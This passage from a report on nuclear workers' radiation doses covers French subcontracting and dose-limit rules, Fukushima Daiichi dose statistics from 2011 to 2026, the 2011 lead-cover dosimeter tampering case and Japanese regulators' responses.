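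Long chains of subcontractors make this division harder to apply, because they put more companies between the operator and the employer. EDF says it has limited subcontracting to three tiers in its tenders since July 2012. But there were ten tiers on the site at the Paluel plant when a steam generator fell during a replacement in March 2016, according to an expert report commissioned by the plant's health and safety committee. French rules now limit operators to two tiers. Cadalen and colleagues argue that EDF gets around this limit by awarding broad contracts to one main company, which then brings in many others.

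### When the worker crosses a border

In 2011 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency surveyed twelve countries, nine of them in the European Union, about workers who take temporary jobs abroad. All twelve applied the same rules to outside workers as to a plant's permanent staff. A worker is therefore subject to the dose limit of the country where the plant is, regardless of the limit at home.

Dose limits and the periods over which doses were counted differed even within the European Union. Seven countries counted the annual dose by calendar year, and three counted it over a rolling twelve months. Some applied a five-year limit, and Germany and Austria also limited a worker's lifetime occupational dose to 400 mSv.

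A rolling window prevents a worker from receiving a full allowance in December and another in January. It applies the principle of the "sliding quarter" that Mary Melville proposed in the United States. ASNR recorded one case in which a dose of 23.49 mSv in 2023 kept a worker over the French limit until November 2024, although the worker did not exceed it within calendar year 2024.

Dose limits are harder to apply when a worker moves between countries that set different ones. If a European worker has already received 10 mSv and takes a job in a country with a limit above 20 mSv a year, the plant there does not have to observe the European limit. The Nuclear Energy Agency also considered a worker who lawfully receives 40 mSv abroad and then returns to a country with a limit of 20 mSv. Its survey had not covered this case, and the agency thought the worker's treatment would depend on the home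 country's law. It recommended that the operator and the employer agree on the expected dose in advance, and suggested that their contract could set a lower ceiling.

Passbooks can also be unreliable. Workers lose them, some workers have several, and some terms in them differ in meaning from country to country. A worker can also fail to mention a job. In the United States, dosimetry services report only to the plant's operator, who then reports to the worker and, at the end of the year, to the government. A European employer may therefore learn of a dose received there only if the worker or the US operator discloses it. The agency recommended prompt passbook entries and official results from the worker's home dosimetry service, but accepted that these could not always prevent concealment.

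Its report described workers as the only link between their jobs in different countries and told them to keep their own records up to date. But if Thébaud-Mony is right, these workers have the most to lose from an accurate record.

Most workers never come close to a limit. The agency thought the most likely exceptions were people with highly specialised skills, because they are in demand at plants in several countries. A complete record prevents the operator of a new plant from treating these workers as if they had no previous dose. But it does not stop an operator from replacing a worker whose allowance has run out with one who still has a full allowance.

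### No temporary workers in the most radioactive areas

French law also restricts who may enter areas with the highest dose rates. OPPBTP's *Article D4154-1 du Code du travail* (2022) lists work for which employers may not use agency workers or people on fixed-term contracts. Most entries concern dangerous chemicals, but one covers work in any zone where a person could receive 2 mSv or more in one hour, and the most exposed roles in a radiation emergency.

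Many steam generator jobs would fall under this ban, because dose rates in the channel head, and even on the platform outside, can be several times the threshold. The threshold applies to the zone, so the ban appears to cover even a two-minute visit. Without the ban, an employer might use up temporary workers' annual dose allowance there within minutes, and would then have little reason to keep them on.

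OPPBTP's *Article D4154-3 du Code du travail* requires employers seeking an exemption to apply to the regional labour director by registered letter, enclosing the opinions of the staff committee and the occupational doctor.

The ban depends on the worker's employment contract, not on who the employer is. A contractor can still send a permanent employee into the channel head and replace that person with another when the first one's dose allowance runs out, so a contractor with enough permanent staff can divide a high-dose job just as before. The company will find it harder to dismiss those workers afterwards, but the two articles do not limit how many of them it sends in or their total dose.

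### Making the contract long enough for the dose

Employers can still use temporary workers where the dose rate is below the threshold of 2 mSv an hour, but doses there can build up quickly. At 1.9 mSv an hour, a worker would receive 8 mSv in a little over four hours. French law therefore scales the annual limit to the length of the contract.

OPPBTP's *Article L1243-12 du Code du travail* (2022) sets out the rule for fixed-term contracts. Suppose a worker has a three-month contract and receives 8 mSv:

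1. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the scaled limit is a quarter of 20 mSv, or 5 mSv.
2. The worker's 8 mSv is above that, so the employer must offer an extension.
3. The extended contract has to be long enough for its scaled limit to reach 8 mSv. Since 8 is two-fifths of 20, the total must be two-fifths of a year, or 4.8 months.
4. The employer must therefore offer at least another 1.8 months of work, or about 55 days.

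In general, if *D* is the worker's dose in millisieverts, the contract must last at least

*T* = 12 × *D* / 20 = 0.6 × *D* months.

Each millisievert thus requires about 18 days of employment. The table applies the formula to several contracts, assuming the worker receives no further dose during the extension.

| Original contract | Scaled limit | Dose received | Total contract needed | Extension the employer must offer |
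|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 mSv | 5 mSv | 3 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 5 mSv | 4 mSv | 3 months | none |
| 3 months | 5 mSv | 8 mSv | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 3 months | 5 mSv | 15 mSv | 9 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 10 mSv | 8 mSv | 6 months | none |

Any further dose makes the extension longer. The scaled limit grows by about 1.67 mSv with each extra month. If the worker with 8 mSv receives another 1 mSv a month, the gap between dose and limit closes by only 0.67 mSv a month, and the contract has to last 7.5 months in total. At 1.67 mSv a month or more, the gap never closes. The employer has a strong reason to move the worker to a job with little or no radiation.

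OPPBTP's *Article L1251-34 du Code du travail* (2023) applies the same calculation to agency workers. The agency must offer one or more new contracts, starting within three working days of the end of the previous one. In both cases, the worker can decline the offer. An employer who breaks the rule on fixed-term contracts faces a fine of 3,750 euros, according to French Business Law's *Article L1248-9 of the French Labour Code*. A repeat offence carries a fine of 7,500 euros and six months in prison. A first fine could cost less than the wages for an extension of several months, so the threat of prison may matter more to an employer that regularly breaks the rule.

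The rule entitles a worker who receives 20 mSv to the offer of a full year's employment. Without it, an employer could use up the worker's 20 mSv in a few weeks, let the contract expire and hire a replacement. The worker's dose and cancer risk stay the same, but the worker is paid for longer and the employer saves much less by replacing people quickly. The two articles cover only fixed-term and agency workers, so a contractor's permanent employee who runs out of dose allowance has to rely on ordinary employment protection.

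The rule can also encourage dose spreading. Suppose the employer already has two workers on three-month contracts. If one does the whole job and receives 8 mSv, the employer must offer an extension of 1.8 months. If they share the job and receive 4 mSv each, both are below 5 mSv and the employer does not have to offer an extension. This is true even if the second entry adds enough dose to bring each worker to 4.5 mSv, which raises the collective dose from 8 to 9 mSv.

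### Limits on each worker and the number of workers

The French legal version of ALARA also covers the number of people exposed. But the Direction générale du travail and Autorité de sûreté nucléaire explained that employers must set a numerical target only for individual doses, not for the collective dose. For each worker in a controlled area, the employer must define a dose constraint in advance, a planning ceiling below the legal limit.

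Individual constraints also encourage a more even distribution of dose. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dose constraints* (2011) described fair distribution among workers as one of their purposes, and warned that reducing doses without them could make the distribution more unequal. A plant trying only to minimise the total dose might give a difficult job to its two fastest specialists. A constraint could require it to use six people instead, which would raise the total if the other four were slower.

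The 2026 bill would go further by lowering the French limit from 20 to 5 mSv over twelve months. In 2024 only 3,139 of the nearly 249,000 monitored workers in all sectors received 5 mSv or more, so most would notice no difference. For the hypothetical steam generator repair used earlier, however, cutting each worker's allowance to 5 mSv would increase the crew from 53 people to 250 and the collective dose from 1,053 to 1,250 mSv. A plant that struggled to find 250 qualified people might reduce the radiation first, for example by cleaning or shielding the generator, but the lower limit would not require it to.

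The bill would also ban contractors from areas with a radiation risk. EDF would then have to employ the people who do this work and decide for itself what happens to those who have used up their dose allowance. The plants would still need the same repairs, so unless they also changed how they did them, EDF's own staff would receive the dose that contractors' staff receive now.

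## Fukushima Daiichi: who received the dose from 2011 to 2026

Japanese dose statistics, unlike French ones, separate contractors' staff from the operator's. The most detailed cover Fukushima Daiichi, a plant on the Pacific coast where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has published monthly tables since then. Multiplying the number of workers in each group by their average dose shows that contract workers received about 87% of the roughly 889 person-sieverts (person-Sv) that workers at the plant accumulated up to March 2026.

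### The emergency limit of 250 mSv

Before the accident, Japanese law limited workers in a nuclear emergency to 100 mSv. On 14 March 2011, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) raised this to 250 mSv for Fukushima Daiichi, effective the next day. MHLW's *Responses and Actions Taken by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare* explains that the ICRP advised a ceiling of about 500 mSv in serious accidents, except for saving lives, and that the ministry thought doses below 250 mSv might not cause acute symptoms. The government's Radiation Council agreed to the change.

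The point about acute symptoms does not cover cancer. In *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, Iida (2026) objected that the government never properly explained the higher limit or checked afterwards whether it was valid. Iida works for the Tokyo Occupational Safety and Health Center, which campaigns for workers.

The ministry withdrew the 250 mSv limit in stages. On 1 November 2011 it returned new workers to a limit of 100 mSv, except for those keeping the reactors cool or preventing radioactive releases in and around the reactor buildings. It abolished the exemption on 16 December, when the government declared the plant stable. About 50 TEPCO specialists in reactor cooling and containment kept the 250 mSv limit until 30 April 2012, presumably because so few people could replace them. Everyone else went back to the ordinary limits of 50 mSv in a year and 100 mSv over five years.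 Under rules in force since 2016, the ministry can bring back the 250 mSv limit by decree in a future accident, but only for key members of an operator's emergency organisation.

Of the around 20,000 people who did emergency work, 174 received more than 100 mSv, and 150 of those were TEPCO employees. All six people who exceeded 250 mSv were also TEPCO employees. The ministry said they probably worked without charcoal filters in their masks and ate and drank in the main control room after a hydrogen explosion on 12 March had filled it with radioactive material. The highest dose was 678.8 mSv. Most of it must have come from radioactive material inside the body, since no employee's external dose exceeded 190 mSv. These overexposures were discovered only in June, so for three months nobody could have used the limit to stop the six from working.

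### From employees to contractors

In the first three weeks, TEPCO's own employees received most of the dose. TEPCO's cumulative table, with figures up to March 2018, shows how this changed.

| From 11 March 2011 to the end of | TEPCO employees | Contract workers | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | 1,696 × 31.53 mSv = 53.5 person-Sv | 2,277 × 14.18 mSv = 32.3 person-Sv | 38% |
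| September 2012 | 3,589 × 25.07 mSv = 90.0 person-Sv | 20,707 × 10.33 mSv = 213.9 person-Sv | 70% |
| March 2016 | 4,712 × 22.43 mSv = 105.7 person-Sv | 42,262 × 11.76 mSv = 497.0 person-Sv | 82% |

By September 2012 contractors had received 70% of the total dose. Their average dose was less than half that of TEPCO's employees, but there were nearly six times as many of them. The TEPCO employees who were at the plant in March 2011 bore the greater individual burden.

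The cumulative averages also make it hard to see how quickly the pattern reversed, because the employees' figure still includes the very high doses of the first weeks. Between October 2012 and March 2016, employees added about 16 person-Sv and contractors about 283, so contractors received 95% of the dose in that period. Their share has hardly changed since. TEPCO's *Evaluation of the exposure dose of workers engaged in radiation work* (2026) reports that 8,284 contract workers averaged 0.53 mSv and 1,258 employees averaged 0.14 mSv in April to June 2026. The totals were therefore about 4.4 person-Sv for contractors and 0.2 for employees, which puts the contractors' share at 96%.

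Contract workers at Fukushima are much older than the American jumpers of the 1980s. Of the 17,115 who worked there between April 2021 and March 2025, nearly half were 50 or over, according to TEPCO's *Evaluation of the exposure dose of workers engaged in radiation work* (2025). Those under 30 received only about 8% of the contractors' dose. Radiation is riskier for younger people, so the same collective dose probably does less harm in this workforce than it would have among the jumpers.

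### The yearly total and the cumulative total

The next table gives the figures for each Japanese fiscal year, which runs from April to March. The first row also includes the last three weeks of March 2011.

| Fiscal year | Workers | Average dose (mSv) | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Contractors' share | Workers above 5 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 21,138 | 12.50 | 264.2 | 68% | 10,558 |
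| 2012 | 13,742 | 5.74 | 78.9 | 91% | 5,008 |
| 2013 | 14,746 | 5.25 | 77.4 | 93% | 4,914 |
| 2014 | 20,730 | 5.04 | 104.5 | 96% | 6,598 |
| 2015 | 18,196 | 4.27 | 77.7 | 96% | 4,952 |
| 2016 | 15,835 | 2.90 | 45.9 | 95% | 2,860 |
| 2017 | 13,943 | 2.69 | 37.5 | 95% | 2,348 |
| 2018 | 11,306 | 2.44 | 27.6 | 95% | 1,814 |
| 2019 | 10,708 | 2.54 | 27.2 | 95% | 1,844 |
| 2020 | 10,319 | 2.60 | 26.8 | 95% | 1,854 |
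| 2021 | 10,137 | 2.51 | 25.4 | 95% | 1,827 |
| 2022 | 11,314 | 2.16 | 24.4 | 95% | 1,730 |
| 2023 | 11,945 | 2.18 | 26.0 | 97% | 1,975 |
| 2024 | 11,909 | 2.08 | 24.8 | 96% | 1,842 |
| 2025 | 12,030 | 1.74 | 20.9 | 97% | 1,513 |

The yearly dose has fallen by about 92% since the first year, but the cumulative dose rose from about 603 person-Sv in March 2016 to 768 in March 2021 and 889 in March 2026. It will keep growing, because decommissioning will take at least another 15 years. At the ICRP's risk estimate of 5% per sievert, 889 person-Sv corresponds to about 44 expected deaths, and the fiscal 2025 dose to about one. The ICRP's warning against projecting deaths from very small doses applies more to recent years than to the first, when the average dose was 12.5 mSv.

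Most of the decline came before 2018. Over the next six years the yearly dose stayed between 24 and 28 person-Sv.

In fiscal 2014 the average dose fell slightly, from 5.25 to 5.04 mSv, but the collective dose rose by 35% because nearly 6,000 more people worked at the plant. TEPCO was rushing to build facilities for treating contaminated water, and Iida notes that work accidents doubled that year, from 32 to 64. The number of people above 5 mSv rose by about a third. Anyone looking only at individual dose records would have thought conditions were improving a little, although the total expected harm had gone up.

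A similar gap opened between 2021 and 2024, when the average dose fell by 17% and the collective dose by less than 3%. This time, the average fell because the plant had taken on more people for low-dose work, not because it had spread the dose from high-dose jobs across more workers. The whole increase in the workforce was among people who received 1 mSv or less, and the number above 5 mSv barely changed (1,827 in 2021 and 1,842 in 2024).

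### Fukushima beside Japan's other plants

Jiji Press' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation* (2026) compared the reports that operators filed for fiscal 2025. Workers at Fukushima Daiichi received 20.97 person-Sv, which matches the table apart from rounding. The next highest collective dose was 2.22 person-Sv at Kansai Electric's Takahama plant, where all four reactors were running, followed by 0.99 at Sendai. More than 1,500 people at Fukushima received over 5 mSv in the year, compared with 66 at Takahama.

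Leaving the radioactive work to contractors seems to be normal in the Japanese nuclear industry, but the dose they receive is much larger at Fukushima Daiichi. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) in Tokyo compiled figures for every Japanese plant in fiscal 2022. Fukushima Daiichi accounted for 24.42 of the national total of 31.11 person-Sv, and its contractors received 23.29 of the 24.42, or 95%. At the other plants combined, contract workers received 6.54 of 6.69 person-Sv, or 98%. Contract workers averaged 2.4 mSv at Fukushima Daiichi and about 0.2 mSv elsewhere.

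The ten jobs with the highest collective doses in fiscal 2025 accounted for about 8.4 person-Sv, or 40% of the year's total, according to TEPCO's *福島第一原子力発電所 高線量作業における被ばく低減対策について* (2026), a presentation on reducing exposure in high-dose work. More than half of the ten jobs' dose, 4.72 person-Sv, came from building a large cover over the Unit 1 reactor.

### 53,000 workers or 53,000 worker-years

Jiji Press reported that 53,145 workers at the plant had received more than 5 mSv a year since the accident, a count it described as the "cumulative number of workers". Japanese authorities use the 5 mSv figure when deciding whether a worker's leukaemia qualifies for compensation.

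This is almost certainly a count of worker-years, so someone who received 6 mSv in each of four years would count four times. The last column of the yearly table adds up to 51,637. The remaining 1,508 are probably there because Jiji treated March 2011 as a separate year, fiscal 2010, so anyone above 5 mSv both in that month and in the following fiscal year would count twice.

TEPCO's cumulative tables confirm that the 53,000 cannot all be different people. By March 2016, only 22,443 people had received more than 5 mSv in total since the accident. Anyone who exceeds 5 mSv in one year also exceeds it in total, but the yearly counts for the same period add up to 32,030, so some people were counted in more than one year. Applying the same reasoning to the later tables, and using yearly counts where there is no cumulative figure, gives an upper bound of just under 40,000 people for the 15 years.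 The true number is lower because many people worked at the plant in more than one of these periods.

Counting each worker once instead of once a year does not change the collective dose, and neither did the US regulator's correction for workers who appeared in several plants' reports. From April 2021 to March 2025, the yearly tables contain 45,305 worker-years from 19,040 people, and the collective dose is about 101 person-Sv by either count. Each person averaged 5.3 mSv over the four years, although no yearly average was above 2.6 mSv.

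### Five-year accounts and the restart of April 2026

Japan's five-year dose limit applies to fixed periods. TEPCO's first period ran from the day of the accident to 31 March 2016, and new periods began on 1 April in 2016, 2021 and 2026.

The start and end dates of a counting period can affect how many people appear to have a high dose. The accident happened three weeks before the end of a fiscal year. Jiji counted 403 people above 50 mSv in fiscal 2010 and 205 in fiscal 2011, which is at most 608 different people. TEPCO's figures show 944 people above 50 mSv for the two periods combined. At least 336 people therefore passed 50 mSv within about a year of the accident without passing it in either fiscal year. Their doses were not necessarily illegal, because emergency limits applied for most of that time.

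The first five-year account also provides the best evidence that the limit affected who could work. In March 2012, 251 people had received between 75 and 100 mSv. Four years later there were 633, and the number of contract workers among them had risen from 65 to 312. The number of people above 100 mSv stayed at 174 throughout. Nobody else crossed the limit, as one would expect if employers were moving people to other work or letting them go before they reached it.

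On 1 April 2016 these five-year dose totals were reset to zero. A contract worker with 95 mSv on 31 March could receive only 5 mSv more that day, but from the next day could receive 100 mSv over five years, including up to 50 mSv in the first year. Ministry guidelines provide for longer-term dose control for emergency workers who had exceeded the ordinary limits, but a worker with 95 mSv had not exceeded the five-year limit.

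Fewer people were near the limit when the third account closed in March 2026. By the end of November 2025, MHLW (2025) had recorded 186 people above 50 mSv, all of them contract workers and only one above 75 mSv. TEPCO also keeps a five-year account for the lens of the eye, which has had the same dose limits as the whole body since 2021. Recorded lens doses are usually slightly higher than whole-body doses. When the lens account closed, 285 contract workers were above 50 mSv, with a maximum of 78.6 mSv, and no TEPCO employee had reached 50 mSv.

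The restart removed a constraint on these people but did not change their health. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, a worker who had received 70 mSv by March 2026 still carries the added cancer risk from that dose. The new five-year account includes only doses received since 1 April. The highest figure in it at the end of June 2026 was 13.8 mSv.

Fixed five-year periods legally allow a worker to receive much more than 100 mSv within five years. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next, a total of 200 mSv in four years. A rolling five-year limit, similar to France's rolling twelve-month limit, would prevent this.

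TEPCO's own target of keeping everyone below 20 mSv a year largely closes the gap, because a worker who never exceeds 20 mSv a year cannot exceed 100 mSv in any five consecutive fiscal years, wherever the legal period begins. TEPCO's tables show nobody above 20 mSv a year since fiscal 2018. The restart of the legal five-year period in 2026 therefore mattered less in practice than the one in 2016, when nearly 600 people had gone above 20 mSv in the preceding year. However, the law would let TEPCO relax its target.

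Exposure did not surge after the latest restart. MHLW's *Exposure Dose Distribution of the Workers at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2026) lists 8,328 people at the plant in March 2026, and TEPCO counted 8,112 in April. The collective dose from April to June was about 4.6 person-Sv, compared with 5.1 in the same months of 2025.

### Rotation and ordinary turnover

About 8,000 people worked at Fukushima Daiichi in an average month of fiscal 2025, but 12,030 worked there at some point in the year. Some of the difference may come from rotation, in which an employer replaces workers because they have used up their dose allowance. The rest comes from ordinary turnover, as contracts end, specialists finish their part of a job and people find other work.

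Rotation is an official policy. In October 2012, after a case of dosimeter tampering, the ministry issued instructions that included replacing workers who had a high cumulative dose with workers who had a low one.

However, dose cannot explain most of the turnover. In fiscal 2025, 8,375 people, or 70% of the workforce, received 1 mSv or less, far below TEPCO's target of 20 mSv. Their employers would have had no reason to replace them because of dose. Only 635 people received more than 10 mSv, and all but one of them were contract workers. The highest dose was 19.8 mSv. Rotation to limit dose must be concentrated in this small group.

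The number of people who received more than 20 mSv fell from 1,007 in fiscal 2014 to 598 in 2015, 216 in 2016, 74 in 2017 and none in 2018. The collective dose fell by nearly three quarters over the same four years, so many workers would have dropped below 20 mSv even without strict rotation. Rotation probably contributed too, since all doses are unlikely to stay at or below a round number for eight years by chance.

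Workers on the Unit 1 cover received a total of 4.72 person-Sv in fiscal 2025, an average of 8.4 mSv each, so there were about 560 of them. TEPCO could have kept everyone at or below 20 mSv with 236 workers sharing the dose equally. Planners may have left a margin for each worker's other jobs, but a large construction project also needs many workers from several trades, and the dose figures do not separate these reasons.

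Preparing to retrieve a small piece of melted fuel from Unit 2 also involved a high collective dose. According to Iida, TEPCO told campaigners in April 2024 that workers had received about 3 person-Sv, as planned, from two of the preparatory tasks, building an isolation room and opening a hatch, and that the highest individual dose was about 41 mSv. That is more than twice the yearly target, so the worker probably received it over several years. Keeping each worker's total dose from these tasks to 20 mSv would have required at least 150 workers.

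To shield workers on the Unit 1 cover, TEPCO put L-shaped concrete blocks on the reactor building's top floor, which reduced dose rates from 0.58–7.82 mSv an hour to 0.18–1.29. The company estimates that this cut the collective dose for work on the lower frame from 4.10 to 0.82 person-Sv. At the job's average of 8.4 mSv per worker, this reduction equals the dose of about 390 workers.

### Gaps in the dose records

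The records are weakest for the first weeks, when doses were highest. The tsunami had disabled many of the plant's electronic dosimeters, and from 15 to 30 March 2011 TEPCO gave only one to each work group. Workers wrote their names and doses on paper lending sheets. At one point up to 174 of the people listed were unidentified, and TEPCO has never traced ten of them.

Some contractors calculated internal doses differently from TEPCO. After a review in 2013, MHLW raised the recorded doses of 431 workers by an average of 5 mSv and lowered those of 19. The increases add up to about 2.2 person-Sv, less than 1% of the first year's collective dose, but they could be serious for individuals. One worker's recorded dose rose by 48.9 mSv, nearly half the five-year limit.

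Later records are more complete, but they still group all contractors' workers together. An engineer with a permanent job at a large construction company is counted in the same column as a labourer hired by a small subcontractor for three months. The 96% is therefore the share of the dose received by all workers TEPCO did not employ, and how much of it went to temporary workers is unknown. TEPCO's tables also omit doses received at other plants and the reasons workers left. If a worker with 80 mSv stopped appearing in the Fukushima records in 2015, the employer may have moved that person to an office, sent them to another site or ended the contract.

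## Subcontracted workers in Japan: hidden doses, lost jobs and compensation

Contract workers have received nearly all the dose at Fukushima Daiichi since the first weeks after the 2011 accident, and in April to June 2026 all 83 monthly doses above 5 mSv were theirs, according to TEPCO. They are hired through long chains of subcontractors and can lose their jobs if they reach a dose limit, so both they and their employers have a reason to keep the recorded dose low.

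### Layers of subcontractors

Japanese utilities have relied on contract workers for the dirtiest jobs at their reactors since the 1970s. These workers moved from plant to plant, so the writer Kunio Horie called them "nuclear gypsies", a name often used with contempt. Recruiters found some of them at day-labour centres, where unemployed men looked for work.

Hecht's *Nuclear Janitors* (2013) placed the Fukushima workers in this longer history, drawing on research by Yuki Tanaka and Paul Jobin in Japan and by Thébaud-Mony in France. Hecht expected thousands of workers a year to receive well over 20 mSv during the clean-up. The recorded numbers were lower, but their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the dosimeter readings.

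A primary contractor, such as a reactor manufacturer, a general construction company or a specialist nuclear service company, heads each chain. It passes parts of the job to subcontractors, which may hire subcontractors of their own. After the accident, MHLW found that TEPCO did not know enough about how these companies were related, how many workers they had or whether they had trained them. In June 2011 the ministry told the primary contractors to report this information every month. By then, only about 60% of emergency workers had taken the special medical examinations the ministry had ordered, partly because it was hard to collect information through so many layers of contractors.

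Breaches of labour law were common at these companies. In the first half of 2016, inspectors from the Fukushima Labour Bureau found violations at 53 of 118 employers doing decommissioning work and at 271 of 506 doing decontamination, according to a notice published by TEPCO. The figures cover all labour standards, including pay and working hours, so they do not show how many employers mishandled doses.

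### Lead covers at Fukushima Daiichi

The best-documented case of hidden doses involved a crew of about a dozen people who wrapped insulation around the hoses of a water treatment system near the reactors in late 2011. Two newspaper reports, The Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings at Fukushima plant* and The Asahi Shimbun's *Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%*, show how many companies stood between TEPCO and the crew:

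1. TEPCO gave the job to Tokyo Energy and Systems, a company in its own group.
2. Tokyo Energy and Systems passed part of it to Build-Up, a midsize construction company in Fukushima Prefecture.
3. A Build-Up subsidiary was supposed to employ eight of the 12 workers temporarily.
4. In fact, three other companies had supplied those eight, without a licence to provide temporary staff.

A senior Build-Up official acted as foreman. His dosimeter had started beeping when he inspected the site in late November. On 30 November he gave part of the crew a 3 mm lead sheet and had them cut and hammer it into covers for the front, sides and bottom of their dosimeters. The next day he told everyone to wear the covers under their protective suits. Three workers refused, and he sent them back to their lodgings.

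He met the three at an inn the following evening, and one worker gave the newspaper a recording of the conversation. The foreman told them that the 50 mSv annual allowance could run out in three or four months. "You can no longer make a living when the dose runs out," he said. He also admitted that he had faked his own readings. The three left their jobs and went home the next day.

The foreman also had a business reason. He supervised work at other nuclear plants and said he could not let Fukushima Daiichi use up all the doses. Once a crew's workers have reached their dose limits at one plant, a subcontractor has nobody to send to the next until it finds replacements. The driver who took the three workers to their lodgings told them that other companies avoided high-radiation jobs, so the jobs went to Build-Up and paid well.

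The Asahi Shimbun made the case public in July 2012, more than seven months later. Build-Up's president then acknowledged that nine people had worked for about three hours with covered dosimeters. TEPCO and Tokyo Energy and Systems tested the covers and found that they reduced readings by about 30%. At that rate, a worker who always covered the dosimeter could receive about 71 mSv before it showed 50. The two companies corrected the dose records of five workers. The foreman denied that the covers had made any noticeable difference.

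### The search for other cases

The health ministry (MHLW) ordered TEPCO to look for similar cases and then investigated the suspicious ones itself. It published its findings in *The results of the survey on the conduct of radiation exposure dose* (2012). The investigators compared readings from the two devices that workers wore, an electronic alarm dosimeter borrowed for each shift and a glass badge that a laboratory usually read once a month.

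Between November 2011 and June 2012 there were 1,813 pairs of monthly badge and alarm dosimeter readings above 5 mSv. The ministry examined 28 pairs in which the two readings differed by 25% or more. It traced some gaps to data errors, and others to workers who had worn the badge in a contaminated car or in a building with high radiation after handing back the alarm dosimeter. It could not explain some gaps, but found no further deliberate tampering.

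This method could detect regular shielding of one device, but it would probably miss a single day of it. If a worker received 10 mSv in a month, and the alarm dosimeter was under a lead cover for only 1 mSv of that, it would show 9.7 mSv, a gap of 3%.

The ministry also looked for people with far lower readings than the rest of their crew on the same day. It found 22 and accepted their explanations, such as operating machines remotely or waiting behind shielding. A foreman can defeat this check by having the whole crew cover their dosimeters. Build-Up's workers thought their foreman had insisted on covers for this reason.

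The investigators found a more general weakness in the planned doses, which employers used to set the alarms. In work expected to give people more than 1 mSv a day, over 98% of some 17,000 readings were less than half the planned dose. Because planned doses were so far above most readings, an unusually low reading did not stand out, and the alarm often gave no useful warning.

### What happened to workers at the limit

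Many workers reached a company limit long before the legal one. MHLW found that reactor manufacturers and nuclear service companies generally set their limit at 20 mSv a year because their employees also had to work at other nuclear plants. Many general construction companies allowed 40 mSv. Their scaffolders and heavy machine operators could go back to ordinary building sites afterwards.

The companies told investigators that they first moved workers near the dose limit to low-dose jobs at the plant. If that was not enough, construction companies transferred them to ordinary construction or to decontamination, which sometimes meant a change of occupation. Nuclear service companies had less other work to offer, so they rotated staff between branches across the country to even out their doses.

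Employers also had a reason to avoid dismissals, because they feared skilled workers would not come back. Some interviewees said that first-tier companies did the jobs likely to expose workers to more than 20 mSv a year, while companies further down kept their workers below that level to retain experienced staff. If so, workers in the lowest tiers did not always receive the highest doses.

These accounts come mostly from employers reporting to a regulator, and they describe transfers rather than dismissals. They probably fit established employees better than people supplied by a broker for one job, who had no other branch to move to. The ministry advised employers and workers to reach an understanding about job security before anyone reached a company limit. It did not specify how much further work an employer had to offer, whereas French law does for temporary workers.

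### The dose register and the passbook

A subcontractor cannot easily reset a worker's dose allowance by sending them to another plant, because the Radiation Effects Association keeps a national register of doses through its Radiation Workers Registration Center. Every registered worker has a central registration number linked to a radiation passbook. TEPCO must collect this number from everyone who works at Fukushima Daiichi, along with their name, date of birth and employer, and issue them a photo identity card. These records make it possible to add up a worker's doses across several employers, including those that no longer exist.

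But the register cannot correct a false reading. If a lead cover on the dosimeter hides a dose, that dose is missing from both the worker's passbook and the national total. No one can assign a dose to an unidentified worker either, such as one of the ten people on the 2011 dosimeter lists whom TEPCO never traced.

If many workers have recorded doses just below a limit, their employers may have withdrawn them in time or someone may have lowered their readings. Only an independent measurement can distinguish the two. The same difficulty applies to the records of the recovery workers at Chernobyl, known as liquidators. Hecht notes that their number, doses and illnesses have been disputed for years, so official totals alone would be weak evidence that they had stayed within their limits.

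### The UN experts and the Japanese government

In June 2018 three independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council wrote to Japan about the people decontaminating land and buildings in Fukushima Prefecture, mostly outside the plant, where dose rates were much lower. Their letter, OHCHR's *Joint Communication from Special Procedures* (2018), cited reports that large contractors had passed work to hundreds of inexperienced small companies, that brokers had recruited many of the workers, that dose badges had been misused and that tens of thousands of workers had been exploited. The experts said they did not wish to prejudge whether the allegations were accurate.

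The Government of Japan disputed most of this in its *Response to the Joint Communication from Special Procedures*. The experts had written that decontamination workers were subject to the raised emergency limits, but the government answered that the ordinary limits had always applied to them. According to the central register, 76,951 people did such work between 2012 and 2016, and the highest total dose among them was 20 mSv.

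The government conceded more about recruitment. It knew of reports that employers had made foreign technical trainees do decontamination work at Fukushima Daiichi, and it had since banned trainees from the site and barred the organisations responsible from accepting trainees for five years. It also knew of reports that brokers had pushed asylum seekers into the work by falsely promising them longer stays in Japan. Its answer about homeless people was less convincing. It said that subcontractors never hired people whose identity was unknown, but supported this only by saying that contractors had to make subcontractors check workers' identities.

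The experts made their concerns public that August in UN's *Japan* (2018). They warned of "possible exploitation by deception regarding the risks" and of workers having to choose between their health and their income. The government had told them that the figure of 46,386 workers for 2016 did not come from the health ministry and that the register showed 36,046. The experts said they had taken this reply into account, but they still attributed the higher figure to the ministry. Tempo's *Japan* reported that Japan's Foreign Ministry called the statement "extremely regrettable".

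The government did not fully answer the concern about workers' health after they leave. The experts' letter repeated a warning from a 2012 UN visit that many short-term workers hired through layers of subcontractors had no proper long-term monitoring. In reply, the government pointed to medical examinations when workers are hired or reassigned and every six months. Someone who leaves after three months may therefore be examined only when hired.

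The roughly 20,000 people who did emergency work at the plant in 2011 are better covered. MHLW reported that nearly all of them have a registration card for long-term health checks. Those who received more than 50 mSv are offered eye examinations for cataracts, and those above 100 mSv cancer screening. The government takes over the checks for people who have moved to jobs without radiation exposure or are out of work.

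### The current rules for contractors

In 2015 the ministry drew up new guidelines for Fukushima Daiichi, partly because the total dose remained high even as the average fell, according to a ministry notice published by TEPCO.

MHLW's *Guidelines on Occupational Safety and Health Management* (2015), last amended in May 2025, makes the primary contractor responsible for knowing the dose of every worker in its chain. The main duties on doses are these:

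- TEPCO lends an alarm dosimeter to each worker individually. Previously, one person often collected them for a whole group.
- Workers receive a written record of the day's external dose when they return the dosimeter, and a notice of their total dose each month.
- TEPCO and the primary contractor set the alarm as close as possible to the highest dose expected that day.
- They investigate readings that are remarkably low, for example 5–10% or less of the alarm setting or of the highest reading in the same crew.

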